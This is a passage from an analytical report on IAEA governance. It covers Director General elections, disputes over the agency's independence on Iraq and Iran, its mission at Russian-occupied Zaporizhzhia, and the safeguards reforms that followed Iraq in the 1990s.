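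The 2009 election reflects less well on the two-thirds requirement. A simple majority would have elected Amano in March. The requirement delayed his election until July, and about a third of the governors opposed him throughout. Because no bloc has the 24 seats needed to win, the requirement guarantees that a Director General has support beyond one bloc, but not that opponents accept the result.

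The elimination rounds may also work against compromise candidates. Each governor votes for one person, so a candidate who is everybody's second choice can finish last and drop out. The ballots recorded only first choices, so it is impossible to know whether Echávarri was such a candidate. A Board could identify such candidates by letting governors mark everyone they would accept.

Rauf worries instead that the last few votes become valuable enough to buy. He writes that recent elections may have involved vote swapping across organizations, promises of senior jobs and loans between governments. In 2009 the Joint Inspection Unit reported similar allegations about UN bodies in general, including gifts, trips and pledges of donations. Neither account links a specific deal to a vote at the IAEA. But the incentive is real, since a candidate with 22 supporters may need only one or two more, and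 a secret ballot makes it hard to see why a government switched its vote. Secrecy also makes a deal harder to enforce, because the buyer cannot check how the government voted.

Rauf would drop the separate votes on the "leading" and "second" candidates and hold the final rounds without a break, to leave less time for bargaining. Without a break, the Board would deadlock more often, because governors vote on instructions from their capitals and many would have to repeat the same vote. The Chair planned an overnight break in March 2009 partly so that delegations could ask for new instructions. Rauf also proposes publishing a job description, which does not have this drawback. He points out that candidates for middle-ranking professional posts at the agency go through stricter vetting than candidates to lead it.

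Deadlocks have so far done the agency little harm. In 2009 the Board started voting eight months before ElBaradei's term expired, and in 2019 Feruta ran the Secretariat while the governors voted. But the rules do not limit how many times the Board can reject every candidate and start again, so a third of the governors could in principle keep the post without a permanent holder for as long as they voted together.

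### The choice due in 2027

Grossi's second term ends in December 2027. Under the 1991 timetable, the Board should have opened the process in September 2026, with nominations early in 2027 and a decision in June. As of early December 2026, no candidate appears to have declared. No rule prevents Grossi from seeking a third term, and he will automatically count as a candidate if he makes himself available.

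The post could also fall vacant much sooner, because Grossi has stayed in it while running for UN Secretary-General, as PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for Un Boss* (2026) reported. The new Secretary-General's term begins in January 2027, and ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that the Security Council had not agreed on anyone by 4 December. If Grossi won, the Board would probably have to shorten its timetable again, despite Russia's request in 2019. That year, the decisive ballot came just over three months after Amano's death.

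The current Board will hold the vote if it takes place by June 2027. The 16 Western-aligned governors would need eight of the other 19 to reach 24 votes. The 17 governors from Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and South East Asia could reach 24 with Russia, China and five Western-aligned governors.

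## What the Director General can do without the Board

Article VII of the IAEA Statute puts the Director General under the Board's control and requires the Director General to follow regulations the Board adopts. But the Board usually acts on what the Director General has already written, requested or negotiated.

| Subject | Reserved for the Board | Left to the Director General |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected breach | Making a finding and reporting it to the Security Council | Wording the report and, within limits, choosing when to send it |
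| Access | Declaring that access is "essential and urgent" | Asking a state for it |
| Agreements | Approving a safeguards agreement | Negotiating how to carry it out |
| Staff | Setting the rules on appointment and dismissal | Choosing the people |
| Publicity | Adopting resolutions | Giving speeches and interviews |

The Director General must pass any report of non-compliance to the Board, but has much more freedom while the Secretariat is still deciding what its evidence shows. The power to appoint staff adds to this influence, because the head of safeguards decides which cases are credible enough to pursue. That may be why Amano reportedly mentioned senior appointments when he reassured American diplomats in 2009.

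A Director General can also visit a country and tell the Board afterwards. In February 2003, at the Iranian government's invitation, ElBaradei toured nuclear sites in Iran, including a pilot enrichment plant. He told the governors about the trip a month later (ElBaradei, 2003, *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*).

### Iraq in early 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under a Security Council resolution that gave the country a final chance to disarm. ElBaradei therefore reported directly to the Council, and the Board did not have to approve the reports.

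On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that 218 inspections at 141 sites had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. His statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, explains how inspectors tested the main allegations. The United States believed that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Inspectors examined design papers, purchase records and committee minutes, and traced the tubes' unusual specifications to a few imported rockets that Iraqi engineers had measured before 1987. They concluded that Iraq probably wanted the tubes to make copies of those rockets.

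Several governments had also supplied documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. Inspectors compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded, with outside experts, that they were not authentic. The agency was still looking into Iraq's magnets, and ElBaradei acknowledged that outside pressure had possibly made Iraq more cooperative.

France, Russia and China wanted inspections to continue, while the United States and the United Kingdom argued that only the threat of force had produced any progress (United Nations, 2003). Nine days later, US Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei "frankly, is wrong" (Media Matters, *NBC's O'Donnell allowed Cheney to mislead on CIA Iraq intelligence “breakdown”*, 2006). The United States and its allies invaded that month, and their own search later found no revived nuclear programme.

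ElBaradei had been right, but this did not stop the war or give the agency control over access to Iraq. He later had to ask for his inspectors to be let back in (UN News, *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*).

### The 2007 work plan with Iran

In August 2007 the Secretariat and Iran agreed on a work plan for settling old questions one at a time. The subjects included plutonium experiments, centrifuge purchases and uranium contamination at a university. The Board had asked the agency to clear up such questions but had not approved the plan's terms in advance.

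Western governments objected that Iran could use the plan to delay sanctions. The Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, but the plan did not require it to. The Secretariat had also confirmed that the plan listed all the remaining questions about Iran's past programme, and agreed that inspections would become routine once Iran had answered them. The Non-Aligned Movement welcomed the plan.

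The plan did buy Iran some time, because in September 2007 the United States, Russia, China and the three European powers agreed to wait for ElBaradei's next report before voting on more sanctions. But it also produced answers, and by February 2008 the Secretariat considered the listed questions settled, except for those about alleged weapons studies. The next month the Council adopted new sanctions and, in the same resolution, welcomed the agreement that Western diplomats had criticized.

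ElBaradei's promise that the list was complete was his hardest concession to defend, because inspectors cannot know what they will find later. In 2019, they began asking about uranium traces at places not on the list.

### The annex of November 2011

The questions about weapons studies remained open, and in 2009 France and Israel pressed ElBaradei to publish what his staff had collected. He refused because the agency had not been able to authenticate much of it. Two years later Amano chose to publish, attaching a long annex on possible weapons work to a regular report on Iran.

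The Board had asked for regular reports and had told Iran to cooperate on these questions, but Amano decided to publish the evidence in such detail and to do so that November. In the annex, the Secretariat said its sources were more than a thousand pages of documents, information from over ten governments and its own inquiries. It judged the information credible overall and concluded that Iran had run an organized programme of weapons-related work until the end of 2003, and that some of it might have continued.

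Iran called the report politically motivated, and Russia also criticized its publication. Yet ten days later Russia and China joined 30 other governors in voting for a resolution that told Iran to answer the questions. In its final assessment in 2015, the Secretariat confirmed that there had been a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. It said the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and that the Secretariat had no credible signs of such work after 2009.

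The 2015 assessment supports the annex, but Amano's staff wrote both, so it is not an independent check. Outsiders also could not examine most of the intelligence. The leaked cable in which Amano reportedly sided with Washington on Iran gave many readers reason to want more proof than the agency could publish.

### Grossi's agreements with Tehran

Grossi has relied more on personal negotiation. In February 2021, when Iran was about to stop applying the Additional Protocol, he flew to Tehran and reached an agreement that kept some monitoring in place. Other agreements followed.

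| Date | What Iran agreed or offered | Board meeting opened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2021 | Keep cameras running but hold on to the recordings | 1 March | Iran never handed the recordings over |
| 12 September 2021 | Let inspectors service the cameras | 13 September | Iran at first kept them out of one workshop |
| 5 March 2022 | Explain uranium traces by June | 7 March | The Secretariat did not find the answers credible |
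| 4 March 2023 | Allow more monitoring and access | 6 March | Iran carried it out only in part |
| 14 November 2024 | Stop adding to its 60 percent enriched uranium | 20 November | The offer lapsed after the Board's resolution |
| 9 September 2025 | Follow a process for inspecting bombed sites | 8 September | Iran cancelled it in November |

The Board approved none of these terms beforehand. Grossi did not need a new mandate because he was arranging practical measures under Iran's existing obligations, or trying to save part of what Iran had accepted voluntarily.

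All six came during a Board meeting or in the eight days before one, which suggests that Iran was trying to prevent resolutions. This worked in March 2021, when France, Germany and the United Kingdom dropped a draft resolution to give Grossi's talks a chance, but not in November 2024, when they and the United States went ahead with one a week after Iran made its offer. A Director General can negotiate without the Board, but much of the bargaining power comes from what the governors might do next, and they can also undo any agreement reached.

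Without the 2021 agreements, Grossi would probably have lost the cameras at once, because he could not force Iran to leave them on. Critics could still say that he repeatedly accepted promises that Iran did not keep. The agreements look worse as a way of settling the questions about uranium traces, which were still open in May 2025, almost three years after the June 2022 deadline.

### Did the May 2025 report prepare the ground for an attack?

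Grossi sent the Board his full assessment of Iran on 31 May 2025. The Board found Iran in breach on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran's foreign ministry spokesperson then accused Grossi of writing a biased report that Western governments had used to justify the finding, and of making the agency a partner in the war.

Jean Krasno, who chairs a campaign for a woman Secretary-General, made a milder version of this criticism to PassBlue. She asked why Grossi had described Iran's non-compliance shortly before the attack when governments already knew about it.

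Grossi replied in interviews that the report contained little new, and that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. He said the decision to use force was political and did not follow from the agency's work.

The record mostly supports Grossi. The Board ordered the assessment in November 2024, and he delivered it in time for the regular June meeting. The governors, not Grossi, made the finding of non-compliance. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, six months before the report. The Secretariat had also written in the report that it had no credible indications of an ongoing secret weapons programme of the earlier kind, so Grossi did not hold this back until the bombing had begun.

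But Iran is right that governments can use an accurate report for purposes its writer did not intend. The reassurance about current weapons work was one passage in a long document about past breaches, and the sponsors of the resolution had no reason to draw attention to it. Grossi could have stressed it publicly before the vote as clearly as he did afterwards.

Iran has also complained that Grossi did not condemn the US and Israeli strikes. It opposed his candidacy for UN Secretary-General for this reason in December 2025, according to Vilches Arguello (2025), in *Iran Opposes Grossi’s UN Secretary-General Candidacy*. Eleven months later, its mission in Vienna accused him of a double standard, according to Press TV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026). Grossi had said in June 2025 that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities,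 but he did not condemn Israel by name.

This fits his approach. He told a press conference in June 2026 that a Secretary-General was there to solve problems, not to be a "secular pope" or a judge, according to the Egyptian news site Veto. A mediator may need to talk to the attacker the next day. ElBaradei was more direct in 2008, when he criticized Israel for bombing Syria's reactor and the United States for withholding its intelligence about the site.

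### Running for Secretary-General while in office

Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General in November 2025, calling him "an impartial and effective interlocutor", according to World Nuclear News' *Argentina nominates Grossi for UN Secretary General role*. The day before, the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council had started the selection process with a joint letter (United Nations, *Letter dated 25 November 2025 from the President of the General Assembly*, 2025). They wrote that candidates with jobs in the UN system "should consider suspending their work" during the campaign, to avoid conflicts of interest and unfair advantages.

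Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica temporarily stepped aside as head of the UN's trade and development body. In PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026), she said that a conflict of interest could involve travel, publicity and access to governments as well as misuse of a post. Grossi stayed in his post, answering that the letter obliged him only to consider the matter, that he had done so, and that his duties required him to continue. He informed the Board, which does not appear to have objected, and said he would pay for his campaign himself.

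Critics complained that the job let Grossi meet leaders whose votes he needed. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, a researcher in international law, pointed to several closed-door meetings with US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. A former senior UN official raised a more serious problem for the agency. If something went wrong at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, Russia could tell Grossi to back off, and he would know that Russia could veto his candidacy. The official thought an acting head might resist such pressure better, but admitted this was speculation.

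Sam Daws, who worked in Kofi Annan's office at the UN, defended Grossi as "quite a neutral, steady, international civil servant". Daws noted that the IAEA is only loosely attached to the UN, but later wrote that the request probably still applied to Grossi. Grossi told RIA Novosti in October 2026 that the head of any international organization must keep an independent position, and that he already worked this way at the IAEA.

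Grossi's reading of the letter is correct, but his claim that he had to stay is less convincing. Feruta ran the Secretariat for several months in 2019 after Amano's death, so the agency can work under an acting head. Nobody has shown that Grossi changed a report or a statement to win votes. But outsiders can no longer easily tell whether he is being careful because he is a mediator or because he is a candidate.

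The Security Council held its tenth straw poll on candidates for Secretary-General on 30 November 2026. A candidate needs at least nine votes in favour and no veto from the five permanent members (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026). ABC News published the results for the four leading candidates.

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
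|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

To win, Grossi would need at least two more votes in favour, and all three permanent members opposed to him would have to drop their objections. The ballots are secret, but Russia and China can account for only two of those three, so at least one of the United States, the United Kingdom and France discouraged him. If he was trying to please the Western powers, as some critics suspected, he did not succeed with all of them.

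Ten days earlier, Goldberg (2026) had counted him among three real contenders in *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General*. By early December, most diplomats were focusing on Grynspan and Nusseibeh, according to Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group. María Fernanda Espinosa of Ecuador withdrew on 1 December, leaving seven candidates (Farge and Brunnstrom, 2026, *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*). The Council had not chosen anyone by 4 December.

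### How to judge a Director General's independence

Every Director General in these cases faced accusations of bias, so an accusation alone is little evidence of it. A better test is how the same person treated similar conduct by different governments. For Grossi, that means comparing his statements about attacks on Iranian sites with those about Zaporizhzhia, where he has usually avoided saying who fired a particular drone or shell. If he does this whoever the attacker is, Iran's charge of a double standard is weak, even if the practice is too cautious.

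Outsiders also need to see the evidence. ElBaradei's Iraq report is the best example, because he explained how inspectors had tested each claim, so governments that disagreed could challenge particular steps. This was easier in Iraq, where inspectors had wide access and were mostly rejecting other people's allegations. Amano was making an allegation himself, partly based on secret intelligence, so he could not show readers as much. A Director General in that position can at least state which conclusions rest on the agency's own inspections and which on material from governments.

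A Director General's willingness to displease the United States, the agency's largest funder, is a revealing test of independence because it can put the job at risk. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, partway through his term. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get the job back. ElBaradei still contradicted the United States over Iraq in 2003. During the war in June 2025, Grossi said the IAEA had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb, which was unwelcome to the United States and Israel.

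A Director General who defies the largest funder can still be partial to someone else. Western governments suspected ElBaradei of being too accommodating to Iran in the 2007 work plan. His record that year was mixed. He made Iran a promise that he could not safely make, but his staff also kept the questions about weapons open when Iran wanted to close them.

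## Acting in a war: the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine on 4 March 2022 and have held it since. Russia has kept its seat on the Board, which has repeatedly told it to leave the plant. Meanwhile, the Director General has negotiated with the Russian and Ukrainian governments to prevent an accident.

Neither the Board nor the Director General can remove an occupying army. The IAEA's safety standards are mostly advisory. The Board's procedure for safeguards breaches does not fit the occupation, because the safeguards agreement covering Zaporizhzhia is with Ukraine, not Russia. The UN Security Council could order Russia to leave, but Russia would veto the order. Nuclear Engineering International reported that two days before Russia captured the plant, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that no earlier war had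 taken place amid a large, established nuclear power programme.

### Why the plant needs outside power

Zaporizhzhia is Europe's largest nuclear plant, with six reactors. None has generated electricity since September 2022, and all six are now in cold shutdown, meaning the chain reaction has stopped and the cooling water is below boiling point. Nuclear fuel gives off heat for years after a shutdown, though less over time, so pumps have to keep cooling the reactors and the pools that hold spent fuel. If the pumps stopped for long enough, the water could boil off and the fuel could melt and release radioactive material.

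The pumps normally run on electricity from the grid. The plant had ten outside power lines before the war, but by November 2026 it depended on one, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). The plant has 19 emergency diesel generators as backup if that line fails.

The line went dead on 25 November 2026, reportedly because of military activity, and the plant lost all outside power for the 28th time during the war. Four generators started automatically, and the operators later turned two of them off to save fuel. They also switched off the site's heating and the pumps for all six reactors, and ran only the pumps for two spent fuel pools. The water stayed within safe temperatures but was getting warmer, so they would have to restart other pumps from time to time. They could switch pumps off because the nuclear fuel had been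 cooling for more than four years. Soon after a shutdown, they would have had much less time to restore cooling.

### The Board's resolutions

Poland and Canada called an emergency Board meeting a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to the Polish government's *The IAEA Board of Governors in Vienna adopted a Resolution* (2022). Russian troops had already taken Chornobyl. On 3 March the Board adopted a resolution, *The safety, security and safeguards implications of the situation in Ukraine* (2022), which called on Russia to stop all actions at Ukraine's nuclear facilities. Russia captured the Zaporizhzhia plant the next day.

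The Board has since adopted five more resolutions on the safety of Ukraine's nuclear plants.

| Date | What the Board demanded or declared | Yes | No | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2022 | Russia must stop all actions at Ukraine's nuclear sites | 26 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 15 September 2022 | Russia must stop all actions at Zaporizhzhia so that Ukraine can regain control | 26 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
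| 17 November 2022 | Russia must withdraw its personnel and drop its claim to own the plant | 24 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 7 March 2024 | Russia must withdraw, and Ukraine must get the plant back immediately | 20 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 12 December 2024 | Attacks on the plants' power supply threaten nuclear safety | 22 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 March 2026 | Same warning, and the Director General should propose further safety measures | 20 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

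The first count comes from AFP's *UN watchdog urges Russia to 'cease actions' at nuclear sites* (2022) and Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Board Passes Resolution Condemning Russia*. The next two come from World Nuclear News' *IAEA board calls for Russia to hand over control of Zaporizhzhia* and Ukrinform's *IAEA board again urges Russia to stop targeting Ukrainian NPPs*. Russia's envoy gave the March 2024 figures, which appear in World Nuclear News' *IAEA governors resolution on Zaporizhzhia criticised by Russia*. The last two come from Ukrinform's *IAEA Board of Governors condemns attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure* and AFP's *US opposes UN nuclear watchdog resolution on Ukraine power grid strikes* (2026).

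The Board also adopted a resolution in July 2024 after a Russian attack hit a children's hospital in Kyiv that received the agency's help with cancer diagnosis (IAEA, 2024).

The Board made the November 2022 demand in response to Russia's attempt to annex the surrounding territory and take ownership of the plant. In its resolution that month, it called on Russia to withdraw its "military and other personnel", so replacing soldiers with Russian nuclear managers would not have been enough. In March 2024, the Board added in *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* (2024) that the plant should operate under its existing licence from Ukraine's regulator.

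#### Why support fell

Between September 2022 and March 2024, yes votes fell from 26 to 20 and abstentions rose from 7 to 12. Ukraine had no seat on the Board in 2022 but had one by March 2024, so the 20 yes votes probably included Ukraine's.

The Board's membership changes each September, which may explain some of the decline. For example, Burundi, Egypt and Senegal abstained in September 2022, and Kenya, Namibia and Saudi Arabia abstained that November. India, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam abstained on all three resolutions that year.

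In December 2024 the drafters left Russia's name out of the text to win wider support, including from China, according to UNN's *IAEA adopted a resolution submitted by Ukraine on security of energy infrastructure*. This meant giving up a clear statement of who was responsible, yet China still voted no, and the total in favour was only two higher than in March.

The milder wording may have helped with some governments. South Africa voted yes in March 2026, Murphy reported, although Brazil, Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia still abstained. The sponsors also lost the United States' support in that vote.

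### Support in the General Conference

Changes in Board membership cannot explain the similar trend in the General Conference, which has adopted a resolution on Ukraine's nuclear plants each year since 2023. The IAEA published the 2023 and 2024 results, and Nuclear Engineering International reported the 2025 vote.

| Year | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes votes as a share of those taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
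| 2023 | 69 | 6 | 33 | 64% |
| 2024 | 65 | 8 | 43 | 56% |
| 2025 | 62 | 7 | 46 | 54% |

In September 2026, 63 countries voted for a resolution on nuclear safety in Ukraine, according to UNN's *Резолюцию по ядерной безопасности Украины поддержали 63 страны* (2026), so support had stopped falling.

Abstentions rose by 13 between 2023 and 2025. Seven fewer states voted yes and seven more took part, so about half of the increase probably came from states that had not voted in 2023. Most of the rise happened by September 2024, before the United States changed its policy on Ukraine, so American pressure is unlikely to be the main cause.

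In July 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 99 to 9, with 60 abstentions, to demand that Russia return the plant, Nuclear Engineering International reported. About 36 percent of the states taking part abstained, almost the same share as at the IAEA two months later. Many governments outside Europe seem to have decided not to take sides in the war in either body.

Russia counts these abstentions as support. After the first Board vote in March 2022, its envoy said that countries with more than half of mankind had refused to back the resolution, according to Interfax's *Russian rep criticizes IAEA resolution on Ukraine's nuclear safety* (2022). The seven countries that voted no or abstained had just over 40 percent of the world's population. In September 2026 Russia's Foreign Ministry said that most delegations had not supported the Conference's latest resolution and that Russia would not carry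 out any of it, according to the parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). The 63 members that voted for it were well under half of the 182 members, though no more than eight had voted against in the previous three years.

### The seven pillars and the resident mission

Grossi concentrated on how to keep the plant safe whoever controlled it. In March 2022 he set out seven "indispensable pillars", which apply the agency's existing safety and security guidance to a war:

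1. Nobody should damage the reactors, fuel pools or waste stores.
2. All safety and security systems must work at all times.
3. Staff must be able to do their jobs and make decisions without undue pressure.
4. The site must have a secure power supply from the grid.
5. Supplies and transport must be able to reach it.
6. Radiation monitoring and emergency plans must work.
7. The site must have reliable communication with the regulator and others.

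The seven pillars gave the agency a checklist for its reports. In November 2022 the Board cited Grossi's assessment that events at Zaporizhzhia had compromised the pillars at all times. By March 2024 the assessment was slightly better, with six of the seven fully or partly compromised.

Grossi led a team to the plant at the start of September 2022. Inspectors checked nuclear material at two reactors that had been refuelled, and the IAEA recommended new backup communication channels because the existing ones had been interrupted. Two officials stayed when Grossi left, and rotating teams of IAEA experts have been at the plant ever since. Agency experts have also worked at Ukraine's other nuclear plants.

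Grossi hoped the officials' presence would calm the fighting, but reports of shelling continued. He also proposed a protection zone around the plant. Months of talks with Russia and Ukraine did not produce one, and he turned to a narrower set of rules.

### The five principles

On 30 May 2023 Grossi put five principles to the Security Council:

1. There should be no attack from the plant or against it.
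2. Nobody should use it to store or base heavy weapons, or military personnel who could launch an attack from it.
3. Nobody should put its outside power at risk.
4. Everything essential to its safe operation should be protected from attack and sabotage.
5. Nobody should do anything that undermines these principles.

The principles do not require Russia to leave. Russia could keep guards at the plant as long as they did not use the site for attacks. This made the principles easier for Russia to tolerate, but the Board had demanded a complete withdrawal six months earlier. In its March 2024 resolution, the Board tried to reconcile the two positions by calling Grossi's principles important but stressing that anyone carrying them out must fully respect Ukraine's sovereignty.

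Neither Russia nor Ukraine formally committed to the principles at the Security Council meeting. Grossi's staff have used them mainly as another standard to report against, and even for that they need access to the plant. Russia controls the site, and in 2025 the General Conference was still asking it to give the mission "unrestricted and timely access".

### Local ceasefires for repairs

The agency's most practical work has been arranging short truces so that crews can repair power lines near the front. It negotiates with both sides and sends staff to watch the repairs. The first such truce, in October 2025, helped end a month-long blackout. After another in September 2026, Grossi thanked both governments for allowing the restoration of outside power, according to *Grossi Thanks Russia, Ukraine for Ceasefire to Repair ZNPP Power Supply* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

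The line failed again that November, and the agency started negotiating a ninth truce the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). The truce took effect on 5 December, ten days after the blackout began. Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reported that crews had finished crucial repairs to restore the supply.

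The plant's diesel reserves were limited. In late November the agency estimated that they would last more than ten days. A delivery of 100 tonnes arrived on 1 December, reportedly the first since March.

These truces allow damage to be repaired but don't remove its cause. Grossi also wants both sides to agree on repairing the larger Dniprovska line, so that the plant no longer relies on a single connection. That agreement would be harder to reach because the line's substation also needs work.

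### Complaints from Ukraine and Russia

Ukrainian critics object to the agency's neutral language. Euromaidan Press (2024), a Ukrainian news outlet, complained that neither the Board's December 2024 resolution nor Grossi's regular updates named Russia. Russia complains that the agency will not blame Ukraine for shelling and drone attacks on the plant. In April 2024, for example, drones hit the site, including the roof of one reactor building. IAEA staff confirmed the damage, but the agency did not say who had launched the drones.

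Grossi answers that the agency can help only while both governments will work with it. If he accused Russia of a particular attack, it could shut his staff out of the plant, and if he accused Ukraine, it could refuse to cooperate on repairs to power lines in its territory. Often, his staff also cannot tell where a drone or shell came from.

That is a good reason not to guess who fired a particular shell, but nobody disputes who is occupying the plant, and the agency has taken a position on that. In line with an October 2022 UN General Assembly resolution, it does not recognize Russia's annexation of the territory.

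Grossi's restraint has also helped governments that want to condemn Russia. In November 2022 the UK government told the Board that his latest report was a "stark, independent assessment" of the effects of Russian aggression. The report would have been less useful as evidence if Grossi had sounded like one of Ukraine's allies. The day before the March 2024 vote, Russia thanked him for his work and for stationing experts at the plant. It could therefore reject the Board's demands without expelling the agency's staff.

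Ukraine had a stronger complaint in November 2026, when Grossi proposed appointing Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, as a deputy director general. Ukraine's foreign minister said the country had imposed sanctions on Ferapontov for helping Russia legitimize its seizure of the plant, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026). The post concerns nuclear energy, and a Russian had held it before.

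Grossi replied that he was appointing a qualified individual, not a country. But Ukraine was objecting to what this individual had allegedly done, which the reply did not address. The choice is also harder to defend as necessary for access, since Grossi could have looked for another Russian expert with no role in the dispute.

### What the mission has achieved

The agency's presence has given governments information they would otherwise have had to get from Russia or Ukraine. Its experts have reported on staff shortages, gaps in maintenance and mines between the plant's fences. Elsewhere in Ukraine, inspectors visited three sites at the government's request after Russia alleged that Ukraine was making "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives. They found no sign of such work, and the Board called the allegations unfounded.

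The repairs are the agency's clearest achievement, because crews could not safely work near the front without a truce and the agency repeatedly arranged one. No serious release of radiation has occurred at Zaporizhzhia, thanks partly to the agency but also to the plant's staff, its generators and the long time since the reactors shut down.

It is much harder to show that the mission has deterred attacks. The plant had lost all outside power eight times by March 2024 (Murphy, 2024, *IAEA Board calls on Russia to leave Zaporizhzhia, two years on*), and 20 more times by the end of November 2026. Agency staff have also been in danger. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2024) said that a Russian drone had attacked one of their vehicles in December 2024. There might have been more attacks on the plant if no foreign witnesses had been there, but nobody can measure that.

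The mission has not brought Russia closer to withdrawing. It may even make the occupation easier to sustain, since the repairs it arranges make the plant less dangerous for Russia to keep. But if the agency left in protest, the danger would rise for Ukraine and its neighbours too, and they would have less warning of an accident.

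## Giving inspectors new powers

Agency staff at Zaporizhzhia can see only what Russia allows. In most countries, an inspector's access depends on the state's safeguards agreement. After a secret weapons programme was discovered in Iraq in 1991, IAEA members spent six years arguing over how to widen that access.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had declared two reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Tuwaitha research centre, and the IAEA inspected them. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were separating plutonium and testing equipment for enriching uranium. Inspectors discovered this only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers in Iraq, as Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) recount in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history funded by the US government.

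On routine visits, inspectors could go only to "strategic points", agreed measuring places inside declared facilities. Iraq had also built larger plants at sites it never declared. Some of the secrecy was legal, because a state did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It could almost finish building one without telling the agency.

A state's declaration of its nuclear material is "correct" if everything on it is accounted for, and "complete" if the state has left nothing out. Inspectors had concentrated on correctness. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest the agency may have relied on governments' intelligence services to warn it about hidden sites. Before the war, some governments were tracking Iraq's secret purchases of centrifuge equipment, but they did not give the agency evidence of undeclared work.

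### Reaffirming special inspections

The quickest remedy was to use powers the agency already had. Under the model agreement, it can request a special inspection of additional places if its normal information is not enough. Before 1991, officials saw this as a confrontational step that needed a compelling case.

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections, but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". It also asked states to tell the agency about a new plant as soon as they decided to build it.

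The Board did not resolve whether the Secretariat could use information from outside the safeguards system, including governments' intelligence, to decide where to look. The Secretariat wanted to, but some governors objected, and the Board's decision did not mention the issue. Germany and Belgium complained about the omission, and Germany insisted that the Director General could use any information after assessing it critically.

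A year later the Secretariat used such information against North Korea. It showed the Board American satellite images of what appeared to be two disguised waste stores. The governors accepted the evidence and demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and the Board found it in breach. The only earlier special inspection, in Romania, had been at the government's own request. Demanding a special inspection could therefore show that a state was refusing access, but it did not get inspectors into a site against the state's will.

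### Programme 93+2

In late 1993 the Secretariat began "Programme 93+2", a two-year study of further reforms. By May 1995 it had divided the reforms into those that needed new legal authority for the agency and those that did not.

| | Part 1: existing authority | Part 2: new authority |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Published sources and satellite images | State reports on mines, research, and the manufacture and export of key equipment |
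| Access | Places inspectors could already visit | Every building on a nuclear site, and some places elsewhere |
| Environmental samples | At places inspectors could already visit | At other locations |
| Working methods | Remote monitoring | Short-notice visits and multiple-entry visas |

Environmental samples are often swabs of dust from walls or equipment. A laboratory can find tiny particles of uranium or plutonium in them, which may reveal work the state has not declared.

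Governments disagreed about where the line between the two parts should fall. Some argued that because the agency had to check that declarations were complete, it must have the powers needed to do so, but others argued that each power had to be explicit. Egypt preferred the narrow reading, while Spain suggested that the Board or the General Conference might adopt an interpretation broad enough to avoid formal amendments.

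The Secretariat advised caution. The Board could interpret its own model agreement liberally, but each safeguards agreement was a contract between the agency and a state, so the agency could not reinterpret it alone. States could also allow extra measures voluntarily, but they could withdraw permission at any time.

In March 1995 the Secretariat asked the Board to confirm that the purpose of comprehensive agreements was to verify both correctness and completeness. Brazil's governor objected that this was "a new concept" of their purpose, according to *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013), on the legal blog Arms Control Law. Mexico, India, China, Russia and others had similar reservations.

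The Board compromised by moving the disputed words. It described the purpose as verifying that material was not diverted to weapons, and said the safeguards system "should be designed" to check correctness and completeness. That June it took note of the plan to carry out Part 1 and urged states to cooperate. It did not need a new treaty or each state's formal consent.

### Negotiating the Additional Protocol

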